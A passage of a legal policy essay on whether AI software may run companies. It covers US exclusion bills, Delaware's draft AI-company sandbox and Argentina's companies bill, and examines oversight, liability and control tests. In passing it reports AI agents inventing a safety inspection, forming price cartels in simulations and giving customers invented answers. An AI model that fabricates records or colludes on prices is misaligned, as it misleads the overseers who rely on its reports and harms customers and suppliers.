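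Once Ana leaves, the owner's duty to supervise the AI could fall on Lobby Snacks itself, because the bill defines an AI's owner as any human or legal entity that creates, controls, deploys or operates it. The company would then have to supervise the software that makes all its decisions. A court might instead hold Ana responsible because she deployed the software, but the bill does not settle how long that responsibility would last.

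The bill's rule on property is also unclear. It attributes AI-managed assets to whoever is responsible for the AI's "development, deployment, or operation", but different parties can be responsible for each. At Andon Market, Anthropic developed the model and Andon Labs deployed it. The bill sets no order of priority between developer and deployer, so on a literal reading a model's developer might have a claim to a shop's stock.

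As of July 2026, the Ohio House of Representatives had recorded three committee hearings on *House Bill 469* (2025), the last on 13 November 2025. The Alliance for Secure AI testified in favour of the bill, and TechNet, a technology industry group, testified against it. The bill will lapse at the end of the 2025–26 session unless both chambers pass it first.

According to the radio station MIX 108 (2026), Wisconsin's failed Assembly Bill 959 would have barred AI from serving as a corporate officer or director and from owning or controlling property. Anything an AI generated or managed would have belonged to its developer or owner. On that description, Ana could not have made the software an officer or director, but she could still have followed its decisions. The Wisconsin Legislature's *Assembly Bill 959* (2026) records a public hearing on 4 February. PolicyRisk's *WI SB932* (2026) reports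 that the matching Senate bill failed on 23 March, and LegiScan's *Wisconsin Legislature* page lists the session as adjourned for good.

Missouri's "AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act", as summarised by the Missouri House of Representatives, closely matches Ohio's bill, including the bar on AI officers, directors and managers. A California bill analysed by the state Assembly is much narrower. It would exclude AI systems from terms such as "person" and "member of the public" in laws on public records, open meetings and environmental review. This would stop software from filing a records request in its own name, though a company might still file one that software had written.

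### Who wants a ban, and why

Company law was a minor concern in the early exclusion laws. Liebman recounts that Tammy Nichols, who sponsored Idaho's, warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. Liebman sees the Idaho and Utah laws largely as a reaction against campaigns for the rights of animals and nature. A bill in Washington state came three months after voters in Everett gave a river legal rights. According to The Regulatory Review, that bill and others in South Carolina and Missouri copied Utah's list of 11 excluded categories. North Dakota's sponsor, Cole Christensen, had a different worry, telling Bloomberg Law that groups like the World Economic Forum wanted to "phase out" Congress and the state legislatures (*Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI*).

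Several sponsors give religious reasons. Thaddeus Claggett, who introduced Ohio's bill, appeals to the doctrine that God made only humans in his image. He told reporters that a donkey that could speak would still not be human. Mark Pody, the Senate sponsor in Tennessee, wanted a line between man-made systems and "God-created life". *Legal Personhood of Potential People* (Kalantry 2025) quotes a similar argument from Nichols, who wrote that natural rights come from "human dignity and the Creator—not algorithms".

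If personhood belongs only to humans, it is hard to explain why a company should have it. Kalantry raises this objection to Idaho and Utah, which both preserve corporate personhood. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, written for the Institute for Family Studies, offers a more consistent version of the humans-only view. Ehrett argues that Americans at the founding thought natural rights belonged to human beings, while a business corporation had only the powers in its charter. If the state grants a company its powers, it can require human control as a condition. That would justify a ban on AI-controlled companies as well as on AI personhood.

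Other supporters care mainly about who is held responsible for harm. The sponsor of Oklahoma's bill wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". The state's House passed the bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but it was not among the four exclusion laws that AI Frontiers counted in September.

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, combines this concern with a fear of losing control to AI. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) sets out its case. The law now treats AI as a tool and holds the companies that make it responsible. If AI were a legal person, a firm could set up an AI entity to take risks the firm would avoid, then let the entity fail. Brakel doubts that a fine or the threat of being switched off would deter an AI system the way penalties deter people. A developer can also copy an AI system thousands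 or millions of times overnight, so giving AI the vote or a right to free speech could let it overwhelm human voters and speakers.

The arguments about votes and speech apply to the full personhood of a citizen, which Brakel distinguishes from the "thin" personhood of a company. The argument about firms that fail applies to companies too, as does the historian Yuval Noah Harari's warning, quoted by Brakel, about "corporations without humans" that lobby politicians and sue people. But denying AI personhood would not prevent either problem. Ana gets limited liability from the LLC, and if Bayern is right, an ownerless LLC already has no human behind it. Brakel writes that people can trace a corporation's every decision to an identifiable human director, but existing company law does not guarantee this, since an LLC's filings need not show who makes its decisions. A rule requiring human control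 would serve the institute's aims better than the exclusion laws that Brakel welcomes.

Pope Leo XIV has raised a related objection. Brakel quotes his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, in which he writes that AI systems do not "bear responsibility for consequences". In October 2026, he told AI scientists that giving AI rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, as Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. He also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. Stocking a vending machine involves no such decisions, so his remarks support an exclusion law more than a ban on software running an ordinary business.

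Voters seem to favour the exclusion laws, but the poll Brakel cites is weak evidence of whether they would ban companies like Ana's. In that June 2026 poll of registered voters by Center Square and Noble Predictive Insights, 77% said that AI should always be treated as a tool controlled by humans, and 11% said that advanced AI systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. This is good evidence that few voters want AI to have rights, but neither answer mentions companies. A voter who thinks of AI as a tool might object to software running Lobby Snacks, or might regard the software as Ana's tool for running her own business.

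### Deciding whether a human is in control

A legislature that wants to ban AI-controlled companies themselves needs a test for whether AI controls a company. Without one, a court could not tell which companies were banned, and a state could not tell which foreign companies to turn away. AI Frontiers suggests that lawmakers who worry about AI gaining power could ban only its access to bank accounts or the stock market. Banks would then have the same problem. Lobby Snacks' account belongs to the company, so the bank would have to find out whether Ana or the software was giving the instructions. Such a ban could be powerful if banks could apply it, although a company that dealt only in Bitcoin could operate without a bank.

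Some companies are hard to classify even when everyone agrees on the facts. If an investment fund uses an algorithm to choose every trade and nobody approves the trades individually, a ban on companies in which software makes the business decisions might cover the fund. Yet humans chose its strategy, set its risk limits and can close it. A broad definition of AI makes the problem worse. Ohio's definition includes software that solves problems through "rules-based logic", which could describe a trading program far simpler than Claude. To spare such funds, a ban could list the decisions that a human must make, such as what business the company is in, how much it may borrow and when it should close. Software could then make every other decision.

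Ana could comply with a list like that by approving every proposal unread. The records would show a human decision each time. An inspector might look at how long she took. If the software sends 200 proposals a day and she approves each within two seconds, she is not reading them. Her approval rate would prove less, because a careful owner with good software would also rarely refuse a proposal. A better check might be to insert a proposal that no attentive person would accept, such as the order for 120 eggs at the Stockholm café, which had no stove, and to stop it before it took effect.

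Now suppose Lobby Snacks is a corporation, Ana is its only director, and she spends a year abroad without contacting it. She still has the passwords and could stop the software at any time. If control means the power to intervene, she has it all year, but if it means using that power, she loses control at some point, and the law has to specify when. Delaware normally gives an LLC 90 days to replace its last member, and a ban could set a similar limit on a director's absence. But software can sign many contracts in 90 days, and a one-week limit would also apply to a director who was in hospital for longer than that.

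The problem also arises in real cases, such as Andon Market. An inspector who looked at Luna's daily orders would conclude that AI controls the shop, but one who saw that humans signed the lease and carried out the dismissal might conclude that people do.

Lawmakers could define control by who holds office, which is easy to check in a company's records but also easy to fake, because a nominee can hold the office while software decides. They could instead define it by who has the power to change the software's instructions, cancel its payment card or shut it down. An investigator can test this by asking the person to do it. This test would catch an ownerless company and most nominees, but Ana would pass it from abroad. Only a test of who actually made the decisions would distinguish an absent director from an active one. It would also need the most evidence, including messages, approval logs,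 bank authorisations and testimony from staff and suppliers.

Some of that evidence would come from the software and may be unreliable. One of Andon Labs' agents invented the findings of a safety inspection, and an agent like that might also produce minutes of a meeting that Ana never attended. Records that outsiders keep, such as a bank's log of who confirmed a payment and on which device, would be more reliable, although Ana could still give the software her phone's passcode.

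The law must also settle who has to prove whether a human was in charge. If the state does, it needs to see private operating agreements and internal logs. Putting the burden on companies makes enforcement easier, but firms with attentive owners then have to keep the same records as everyone else. Ohio's bill would put some of the burden on owners, who would have to show that their safety features and risk controls were adequate, but not that a human had made any particular decision.

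## How Delaware's draft would bring AI-run companies under law

A legislature can avoid investigating who controls each company by letting founders declare that software does, and attaching duties to that declaration. Delaware's 2026 draft bill is the most detailed plan of this kind. It would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), a company whose manager is an AI agent. AICs could operate only in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised, time-limited programme that exempts admitted firms from some rules.

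A 2025 resolution required the state's AI Commission to draft a law by January 2026, according to Delaware News. Officials were unsure at first what the law should contain, and Government Technology quotes Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez as saying that they had "way more questions than any kind of answer". Patibanda-Sanchez told the commission that an AI agent might raise money or buy companies but probably could not start an LLC, because of the "human touches" in the state's rules. By December, the Secretary had formed a group to work out a structure, and a subcommittee chaired by Patrick Callahan was preparing to turn the group's ideas into legislation, according to the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025).

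The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) is a 36-page draft dated 2 June 2026. Nobody had introduced it by 19 November, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026). Cyndie Romer, a state representative on the subcommittee, told Spotlight Delaware that the General Assembly would not consider it until 2027. Its wording could change a good deal before then. Because the draft imposes a tax, it needs the votes of three-fifths of the members of each chamber to pass.

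### Getting into the sandbox

Suppose Ana wants to run Lobby Snacks as an AIC. She cannot apply in her own name. The draft's definition of an AIC allows an individual to own one, but under its sandbox provisions only a Delaware "entity" can apply, and their definition of "entity" excludes individuals. As long as the sandbox is the only way to set up an AIC, Ana needs a second company, so she forms Snack Holdings, an ordinary LLC. If the state approves its application, Snack Holdings sets up Lobby Snacks as an AIC and becomes its owner.

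The applicant must explain what the business would do for the public, what could go wrong and for whom, and how the applicant would end the test early. The application must also list past convictions, civil judgments and investigations. Snack Holdings must prove that both it and the new AIC have enough capital, and must swear that it has the technical ability to shut down the AI agent.

A committee with ten voting members decides. The Secretary of State chairs it, and its other members include the Attorney General, the Chief Justice of the Delaware Supreme Court and the chair of the AI Commission. The governor appoints two lawyers and two people with experience in AI, and the Secretary appoints the last two members. A decision needs six votes. Four legislators also attend but cannot vote. The committee normally has 30 days to decide, which is little time to judge whether a new kind of software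 can safely run a business.

Snack Holdings can also ask for exemptions from particular state laws, regulations or licensing requirements. The agency that administers a rule can veto an exemption from it, and nobody can waive criminal law, consumer-protection law or liability for damages. Callahan told Spotlight Delaware that he could not predict which exemptions firms would want. The only business the draft rules out is banking, so in practice the other limits would depend on what six committee members were willing to approve. When a reporter asked whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, the principal drafter, corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, said "fair enough" and added that he did not think a company would do it.

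### One owner and one AI manager

An AIC has exactly one member. Its manager must be an AI agent, which the draft defines as software that makes decisions and acts on set goals "without routine human supervision or intervention". This removes an obstacle in the current Delaware Code, which requires a manager to be a "person". But the draft does not make the software a legal person. If Lobby Snacks breaks a contract, the supplier sues the AIC, just as it would sue an LLC.

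An AIC's public filings would be far more informative than an LLC's. The company's name must include "AIC" or the full phrase, and its certificate of formation must name the member, describe the business and state that an AI agent manages it. The operating agreement must summarise the AI agent's structure, abilities and training. An AIC would also pay a $1,000 annual tax, and its registered agent must serve more than 50 companies that are not AICs, which rules out registered agents set up only to serve AICs.

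The owner keeps several powers that ordinary managers often have. Snack Holdings can alter the agent, replace it or close the company. If Lobby Snacks loses its agent, Snack Holdings must run the business itself and appoint a new agent within 30 days. Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that AI agents could file and defend lawsuits, but the draft provides that "only the member" may start a case in the AIC's name to enforce its rights. If the agent decided that a supplier owed Lobby Snacks money, Snack Holdings would still have to bring the claim.

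It is less clear whether Ana could require her approval for large purchases. The manager has to follow the operating agreement, so she could presumably set a $5,000 limit in it. But the agreement cannot alter the rule that the AI agent manages the company, and an agent that needs routine approval may no longer fit the definition. Human approval of purchases was a useful safeguard in Andon Labs' vending trials, so a drafter who wanted to keep it would be wise to permit it expressly.

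### No sales to individuals

Sandbox participants may test a business only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity that enters into transactions with an AIC, and an entity cannot be an individual. Read literally, the draft would bar Lobby Snacks from selling a can of lemonade to an office worker, though it could sell 600 cans to the worker's employer, which might then give them away. Andon Market, which sells to walk-in customers, would not qualify.

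Hiring may raise the same problem. If employing a person counts as part of the test, Lobby Snacks could not hire the people who refill its machines and would have to pay a staffing company.

Perhaps the drafters meant the restriction to protect consumers during the trial. But it is easy to miss, and other parts of the draft seem inconsistent with it. An AIC has to tell each counterparty how to contact the Attorney General about "a consumer protection matter", and an applicant has to explain how its business would benefit the public. Zeberkiewicz described the AIC's range as "anything that a company can do". If the restriction is deliberate, the sandbox would produce little evidence about how AI-controlled companies treat ordinary customers, who were given invented answers and were not paid refunds in Andon Labs' trials and simulations.

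Before dealing with a company, an AIC must tell it who owns the AIC, where to send complaints, when the test is due to end, and that Delaware is not vouching for the business. The AIC must also disclose the liability protection that it and its owner have, and the terms on where any dispute will be heard.

### What the software knows and means

Many legal claims depend on what someone knew or intended. Fraud, for example, usually requires that the speaker made a statement they knew was false. This requirement is hard to apply to a language model because nobody can say with confidence what it knows.

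Section 81-103 would presume that Lobby Snacks knows any fact that its AI agent holds or can derive from its "structure, abilities, and training". It would also presume that the agent intends everything it does, along with any consequence that an ordinarily careful person would foresee. If the agent falsely told a supplier that a rival had offered a lower price, the supplier would not need to prove that the agent understood it was lying.

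The presumption of knowledge is very broad, because a large model's training includes a great deal of law, chemistry and history, whether or not the model can recall it at the right moment. An AIC that signed an illegal contract, as the agents in Anthropic's shop nearly did with onions, could hardly plead ignorance. The presumption of intent could also hurt the owner. If the software sold a truck for $1, Lobby Snacks would find it harder to argue the sale was a mistake. The draft does not specify what evidence, if any, would overturn either presumption.

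Neither presumption applies to the owner, Snack Holdings. It is liable if it uses the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or if it allows the AIC to do business outside its stated purpose and knew or should have known about it. If the software joins a price-fixing cartel on its own initiative while doing business within that purpose, the AIC is presumed to have intended it, but a claimant would still have to show that Snack Holdings used the AIC to fix prices.

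To help settle such disputes, the AI agent and the owner must each document "any action" in a signed record. Taken literally, that covers every price change. Participants must keep their records for two years after leaving the programme and show them to the programme's administrator on request. A signature proves where a record came from but not that it is true, so an agent that made up a safety inspection, as one of Andon Labs' agents did, could sign a record of it.

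### A $2 million injury

The owner of an AIC must keep it "adequately capitalized" under the tests in Section 81-102. The AIC must be able to keep operating and pay its debts on time, and it must have enough capital for its kind of business. Its total assets must exceed its liabilities, including contingent ones, by more than a minimum amount. It must also hold at least that amount in cash or assets close to cash. The Secretary of State would set the minimum, assumed here to be $250,000.

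Lobby Snacks has $300,000 in cash, no other assets and no debts, and it meets the tests. It could pay Snack Holdings a little under $50,000 in profits and still meet them. Then a machine that the software had ordered for an uneven floor falls on an office worker, who wins $2 million in damages.

| | Before the injury | After the injury | If the owner adds $1.95 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets, all in cash | $300,000 | $300,000 | $2,250,000 |
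| Liabilities | $0 | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Minimum capital (assumed) | $250,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Assets must exceed | $250,000 | $2,250,000 | $2,250,000 |

Section 81-303 appears to protect Snack Holdings. The AIC's debts belong to the AIC alone, and Snack Holdings is not liable for them merely because it owns the AIC. A claimant might argue that Lobby Snacks was only an instrument of Snack Holdings, or its agent. That argument fails if the AIC was adequately capitalised at the time of the accident, as it seems to have been. The worker therefore collects $300,000, or 15% of the award.

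Two other sections suggest the opposite. Under section 81-402(b), the owner "must make additional capital contributions as necessary" to keep the AIC adequately capitalised. After the accident, that would take about $1.95 million. Under section 81-403(c), a creditor can enforce this obligation on the AIC's behalf. Once the worker has a judgment, she is a creditor, so she could apparently make Snack Holdings put in enough money for Lobby Snacks to pay her in full.

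Both readings have support. The duty to contribute is specific, and the capital test expressly counts liabilities, so a court that ignored them would leave part of the statute without effect. But section 81-303 rules out the owner's liability for the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". The draft also lists inadequate capital as a reason for a court to dissolve an AIC, which would be a strange remedy if owners always had to make up the difference. And Zeberkiewicz presented the liability shield to Spotlight Delaware as the reason to join, yet an owner who must cover any loss has less protection than the owner of an ordinary LLC.

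Delaware already lets creditors enforce some duties to contribute capital. In *Tamer Hassanein v NTO Fund I*, a lender sued an LLC and its co-founder, who had promised in the LLC's agreement to contribute enough capital to repay the loan. Under the draft, the duty would instead come from the statute, have no ceiling, and benefit people who had never dealt with the company.

The draft's indemnity rule could also undermine the owner's duty to contribute capital. An AIC must reimburse its owner for amounts the owner incurs in a lawsuit because of its status as owner. The exceptions cover breaches of the owner's duties of loyalty and care and improper payouts, but not the duty to contribute capital. So Snack Holdings might pay $1.95 million into Lobby Snacks and then claim it back. Lobby Snacks would again have too little capital, and Snack Holdings would owe another contribution. A judge would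 surely find a way to end this cycle, but legislators could prevent it by adding one sentence to the draft.

Even if the worker wins the argument, she may not get her money. Snack Holdings is also an LLC, so limited liability protects Ana. To be admitted, Snack Holdings had to prove that it was adequately capitalised, which most naturally means holding at least $250,000 in cash. If that is all it has, the worker can collect at most $550,000 from the two companies. The draft allows an AIC to buy insurance for its owner but does not require insurance for the people it might injure.

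According to Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, Ann Lipton had already questioned on the Business Law Prof Blog whether the new entity would protect its owners as intended. Jenkins had a more basic objection, asking why anyone would want to protect "the owners of Skynet", the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. The worked example suggests that both concerns could be right, for different owners. A wealthy company that owned an AIC directly would be exposed to the $1.95 million claim, while an owner with little money would have little to lose.

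### Stopping a test

The programme's administrator, who is the Secretary of State or someone the Secretary names, can immediately suspend a participant and order its AIC dissolved. The administrator needs only reasonable grounds to believe the participant has broken the law or strayed from its approved purpose, or is "about to" do either. Harm to the interests of Delaware or its residents is also enough. Creditors can instead ask the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, to dissolve an AIC that is short of capital or acting unlawfully.

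An order to dissolve Lobby Snacks would end its right to trade, but the draft relies on Snack Holdings to turn off the software because it gives officials no access to the agent. No agent in Andon Labs' 2025 vending trials resisted a shutdown, so that arrangement may be good enough for a snack business whose owner responds to officials.

A test could last up to 24 months from the day the AIC gets its registration number. The sandbox would close 30 months after it opens, so only AICs registered in the first six months could use the full 24 months. The act would expire 36 months after it became law unless legislators extended it.

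These dates leave legislators little time to learn from the results. The committee must publish a final report within six months after the last test ends. If the sandbox opens six months after enactment and a test runs until the sandbox closes, the report could be due as late as month 42, six months after the act expires. Legislators would then have to decide whether to keep AICs before the report was due. The committee is allowed to publish interim reports, and requiring at least one would fix this.

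### The case for the AIC and who is making it

John Nay and Delaware's Secretary of State make the main case for the draft in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026). They argue that a legal form gives injured people a definite entity to sue, repeating an argument from the 2023 *Science* article that Nay co-wrote. They add that it would make an agent's conduct traceable, and that a prohibition is unlikely to work. If the United States offers no legal form that holds such businesses accountable, they expect the activity to move offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure that no court can reach.

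They also point out that the modern corporation, the series LLC and the public benefit corporation were all controversial before they became common. This is weak evidence for the AIC, because the list includes only company forms that succeeded.

Their point about traceability is stronger. Ana can already run Lobby Snacks through software as an ordinary LLC, and an injured worker can sue the company. The AIC would add minimum capital, a public statement that software is in charge, records of what the software did and a rule about what it is presumed to know. All of these would help the worker, and an exclusion law like Idaho's or North Dakota's would provide none of them.

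But the draft doesn't require an AI-controlled company to become an AIC. Ana could leave Lobby Snacks as an LLC and keep her limited liability, her private operating agreement and her freedom to sell lemonade to individuals. If she gave these up, she would get a manager whose status is certain, possible exemptions from state rules, and protection against the argument that the company was merely her instrument. Some careful firms might accept that trade. A founder who wanted to hide behind anonymous infrastructure would not apply to a committee that includes the Attorney General. The AIC could therefore make well-run companies easier to hold responsible without affecting the ones that worry Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez.

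Callahan made a related argument about accountability at a June meeting. He said that Morgan Stanley was already giving AI agents access to stock trading platforms, and that no one was clearly responsible when the agents' transactions went wrong. His example does not fit the second claim very well, because Morgan Stanley is a large regulated company that people know how to sue.

Nay has a commercial interest in the outcome. He is the founder and chief executive of Norm Ai, which sells AI compliance software and, according to his article with Patibanda-Sanchez, leads the public-private partnership developing the "framework for industry engagement" with AICs. Norm Ai's website presents the article as the announcement of its partnership with Delaware. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* objects that the official who would run the programme co-wrote the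 case for it with the founder of a firm that helped design it.

A company that must document every action its AI agent takes will probably want software to do it. *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*, an article in the newsletter The Innovation Attorney, explains how Norm Ai's product could check each action against the company's limits and record it. The article overstates the draft when it claims that an agent's contracts would bind the company only if a compliance system can prove the agent had authority. The draft has no such rule and simply makes the manager an agent of the AIC. Even without that rule, there is a business opportunity in selling compliance software to these companies.

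Delaware has its own financial interest in the draft. Company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, according to Spotlight Delaware. Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI Commission in June that a new kind of entity would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". When the investor Mark Cuban wrote on X in April that some state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a stablecoin, Governor Matt Meyer replied "On it!" and linked to the sandbox initiative. This makes it more important that people without a stake in the programme can see how it performs. It doesn't make the argument for legal form wrong, and both authors list their positions at the top of their article.

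### Closed records and final decisions

The draft would make that difficult. Records that applicants and participants submit to the programme would be exempt from Delaware's public-records law, and committee members would have to keep them confidential. The public could find Lobby Snacks' owner and purpose in its certificate of formation, but could not see its application, its safety plan or its reports of things going wrong. The draft also does not require the committee to publish the order listing a company's exemptions from state law.

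Businesses have legitimate reasons to keep some of this private. An application might describe how the software works, and a firm might not apply if competitors could read it. A narrower exemption for trade secrets would protect those details while letting the public see accident reports.

The courts would have little role in overseeing the programme. The committee's decisions to admit, reject or expel a firm would not be subject to judicial review under the state's administrative law or "otherwise appealable". Its rules would also be exempt from the usual procedures for making regulations. If the administrator suspends Lobby Snacks, Snack Holdings can appeal only to the committee, which the Secretary of State chairs. The Secretary could therefore both issue the suspension and preside over the appeal.

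Firms at least choose to enter on these terms, but a local shop that lost business because an AIC was exempt from a licensing rule would have made no such choice, and it could not appeal the exemption either. Courts could still hear lawsuits over what an AIC did. But the Chief Justice would vote on which AICs to admit and also leads the court that hears appeals from the Court of Chancery, so the Chief Justice might have to step aside when such a case reached that court.

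Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez describe the programme as a way to test AI-run business "in daylight, under supervision". The draft provides for supervision, but only officials would see most of the information from the tests.

On 26 October 2026 James Comer, chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Meyer asking for documents about the AIC, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Delaware Public Media covered the inquiry within days in *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026). Meyer does not appear to have published a reply. The letter does not stop Delaware from introducing the bill, but it could reveal who shaped the draft and what part Norm Ai played. A similar request might be harder to satisfy once the sandbox was running, because the draft's list of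 bodies that may receive participants' records includes federal agencies, grand juries and foreign regulators, but not Congress.

### Keeping a human at the top

The draft rules out the simplest kind of ownerless company. An AIC dissolves as soon as it has no member, whereas Delaware gives an LLC 90 days. An AIC also may not own another AIC, so Ana could not form two that own each other and then withdraw.

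Ana could still get close with one AIC and one LLC. Snack Holdings, the LLC, owns Lobby Snacks, the AIC. If Ana transferred her membership of Snack Holdings to Lobby Snacks, the two companies would own each other. The draft does not expressly forbid this, provided the AIC's stated purpose is broad enough to let it hold the LLC. Lobby Snacks' certificate would not need to change, because its member would still be Snack Holdings, and the LLC's own membership is private. The committee could remove Lobby Snacks from the programme, but only if it learned of the transfer.

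Ana does not have to go that far. She could remain a member of Snack Holdings and let the same software make its decisions, including whether to replace the agent or close the AIC. The draft calls for a human "member representative" whom the registered agent can contact, but it does not require this person to supervise anything, so an assistant who forwards letters could fill the role.

An academic alternative addresses this gap with a two-tier structure. AI runs an operating company, which may pursue only a stated purpose, and humans must control a holding company above it. The AI could order stock, set prices and hire staff, but only the humans could change the operating company's purpose, expand it into a new business or close it down.

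Delaware's draft already contains much of the lower tier of a two-tier law. An AIC has powers only within its statement of purpose, the AI agent cannot amend that statement, and an owner who knowingly lets the company act outside it becomes liable. The draft also requires a company above the AIC, since individuals cannot apply. The important difference is that a two-tier law would require humans to control the upper company, so Ana could not transfer Snack Holdings to Lobby Snacks or leave it to the software.

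The state would then need a way to tell whether humans really controlled the holding company. A ban poses the same problem, but it should be easier to solve here. A holding company might make a dozen decisions a year, such as appointing a new agent or approving a second line of business, while the software below it makes 200 a day. Ana could reasonably be expected to attend a meeting about each of the dozen and explain her vote. An official could question her about those decisions afterwards, which would be pointless for 200 daily orders of crisps and lemonade.

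Putting a human in charge of the holding company would not by itself help the injured worker, because that company would normally have limited liability too, and Ana could run it carefully but with almost no money in it. Legislators who chose the two-tier structure would still have to decide how much capital the holding company must keep and whether it must cover the operating company's losses. Delaware's draft addresses this in two ways.

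## Argentina's bill and the requirement of a responsible human

Delaware's draft puts an owner above the AI manager, but it does not require a human to supervise either of them. Argentina has spent much of 2026 arguing over whether to require human supervision. On 29 May, President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill to replace the general companies law of 1972. The bill would create two kinds of company that software can run, and its first version seems to have required humans in charge of only one. In August the government promised to make someone answerable for the other kind as well. Under a responsible-human requirement, software could run Lobby Snacks as long as a named person answered for it.

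### Automated companies and DAOs

Argentine law has no obvious counterpart to Bayern's memberless LLC. Before the government sent the bill, El Cronista explained that the law does not recognise a company without people behind it. The members must be humans or entities that humans represent, and most companies need at least two.

The first new form is the automated company, which Perfil's *Fuerte cruce entre Patricia Bullrich y Ricardo Nissen* (2026) describes as a business that uses AI to operate and needs no employees. According to iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026), the bill's original text let AI systems run a company's operations and make administrative decisions without specifying that any human had to be responsible. Ana would probably choose this form if she moved Lobby Snacks to Buenos Aires.

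The second is a company version of the decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, governed by Articles 258 to 265 of the bill. The law firm Marval's summary, *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, translates this type's name as "Decentralized Autonomous Operational Company". Members hold digital tokens instead of shares, and a program called the protocol applies the company's rules. Some protocols make the decisions themselves, while others count the token holders' votes.

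Article 260 requires a DAO's administrators to be human beings, and the company must record their appointment and departure in the public register. Only members whose identity the company has checked may buy or transfer tokens. If the company has to register with Argentina's anti-money-laundering agency, one of its representatives must serve as compliance officer. The company also dissolves if its members permanently lose access to the protocol through no fault of their own. It is less clear what would happen if a founder deleted the access keys on purpose to try to make the DAO ownerless.

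Press accounts of the bill conflict, apparently because they mix up the two forms. The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) reported that the bill's "most autonomous format" needed a human representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability. iProfesional reported that DAOs could have run with no human involvement. Article 260 supports The Next Web's account of DAOs. iProfesional's description fits the automated company, which had looser rules about human involvement than DAOs did.

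The promoter's unlimited liability also protects fewer people than it seems to. The promoter is the person who signs the founding document and sets the company up. Suppose Ana is the promoter of a DAO and orders $40,000 of vending machines in March, before the company is registered. The supplier can hold her liable for that debt. When the company is registered in April, it takes over the debt and Ana no longer owes it. A customer injured by one of the machines in June never has a claim against her as promoter.

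Administrators remain liable for longer, but only for their own deliberate harm, abuse of their powers, and breaches of the law, the company's rules or their instructions. If the protocol cheats a supplier and no administrator has done any of these things, the supplier can collect only from the company. The humans in a DAO would mainly sign documents and deal with the authorities.

### The case for the bill

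Milei's main argument resembles Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez's argument for Delaware's AIC. According to The Next Web, he argued that a defined legal category would make AI-run businesses easier to regulate, because regulators would deal with a named structure instead of software working out of sight. The government also hopes to attract technology investment, and it has presented the category alongside low corporate taxes and a promise not to regulate AI itself.

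The argument that a legal category would make AI-run companies easier to regulate is good only if the category comes with duties. An inspector could learn from a register that Lobby Snacks exists and that software runs it. But if the register lists nobody who can explain what the software did, or turn it off, the inspector is not much better off. A promise not to regulate AI also makes it harder to believe that the category is meant to make regulation easier.

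Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister behind the bill, defended it in June by telling the Senate's General Legislation Committee that there was no reason to think non-human companies would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). Andon Labs' trials give some reason to think they would be, since one agent made up a safety inspection and several formed cartels in simulations. But people who run companies also lie and fix prices, and nobody has compared them with AI agents at scale.

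Muñoz (2026) reported in *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* that the committee hearing raised concerns about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs. Abroad, the historian Yuval Noah Harari responded to Milei by warning about corporate power. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wrote that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop. His objection has the same weakness as the American exclusion laws, because the bill would make the company a legal person, not the software.

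### The government's retreat in August

The committee returned to the bill on 11 August despite criticism of Sturzenegger's proposals, according to Ybarra (2026), in *Senado*. Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, clashed over the bill with Ricardo Nissen, a company lawyer who once ran the Buenos Aires companies registry. La Arena's *Bensusán cuestionó sociedades de IA* (2026) reported that Daniel Bensusán, the committee's vice-president, objected that nobody would answer for any harm these companies did. Strictly, the company would have to pay for the harm from its own assets, but his point holds if it owned very little.

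On 19 August, Bullrich gave way and told the committee that her party and some others wanted to make responsibility for automated companies much firmer by placing it on "physical" people. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) also reported that the government had decided to change the bill, mainly its rules on automated companies.

Bullrich's description of the change leaves unclear whether the responsible party must be a human. She said that the company's administrative body should include at least one "persona jurídica" competent enough to control automated systems. In Argentine law, that term means a legal person such as a company, while a human being is a "persona humana". iProfesional also reported that a natural or legal person would have to take responsibility. Yet Bullrich promised "concrete, physical, human" control, which a company can provide only if a human works for it.

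Suppose Lobby Snacks puts a second company, Snack Watch, on its board. Snack Watch is also automated, so it too needs a legal person on its board, and it appoints Lobby Snacks. Each then has a competent legal person in the required seat, and no human has to appear anywhere. A longer chain would work the same way and be harder to spot. According to Marval, the bill would allow single-member companies of every type and let them own one another, which would make chains cheaper to set up.

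Letting a company do the job has advantages. A firm with ten engineers can monitor the software overnight, carry insurance and cover for staff who fall ill. Legislators could keep those advantages and still ensure individual responsibility by requiring the firm to name a human who performs the role and shares its liability. Britain's Companies Act 2006 has a comparable rule for boards, requiring every company to have at least one director who is a natural person.

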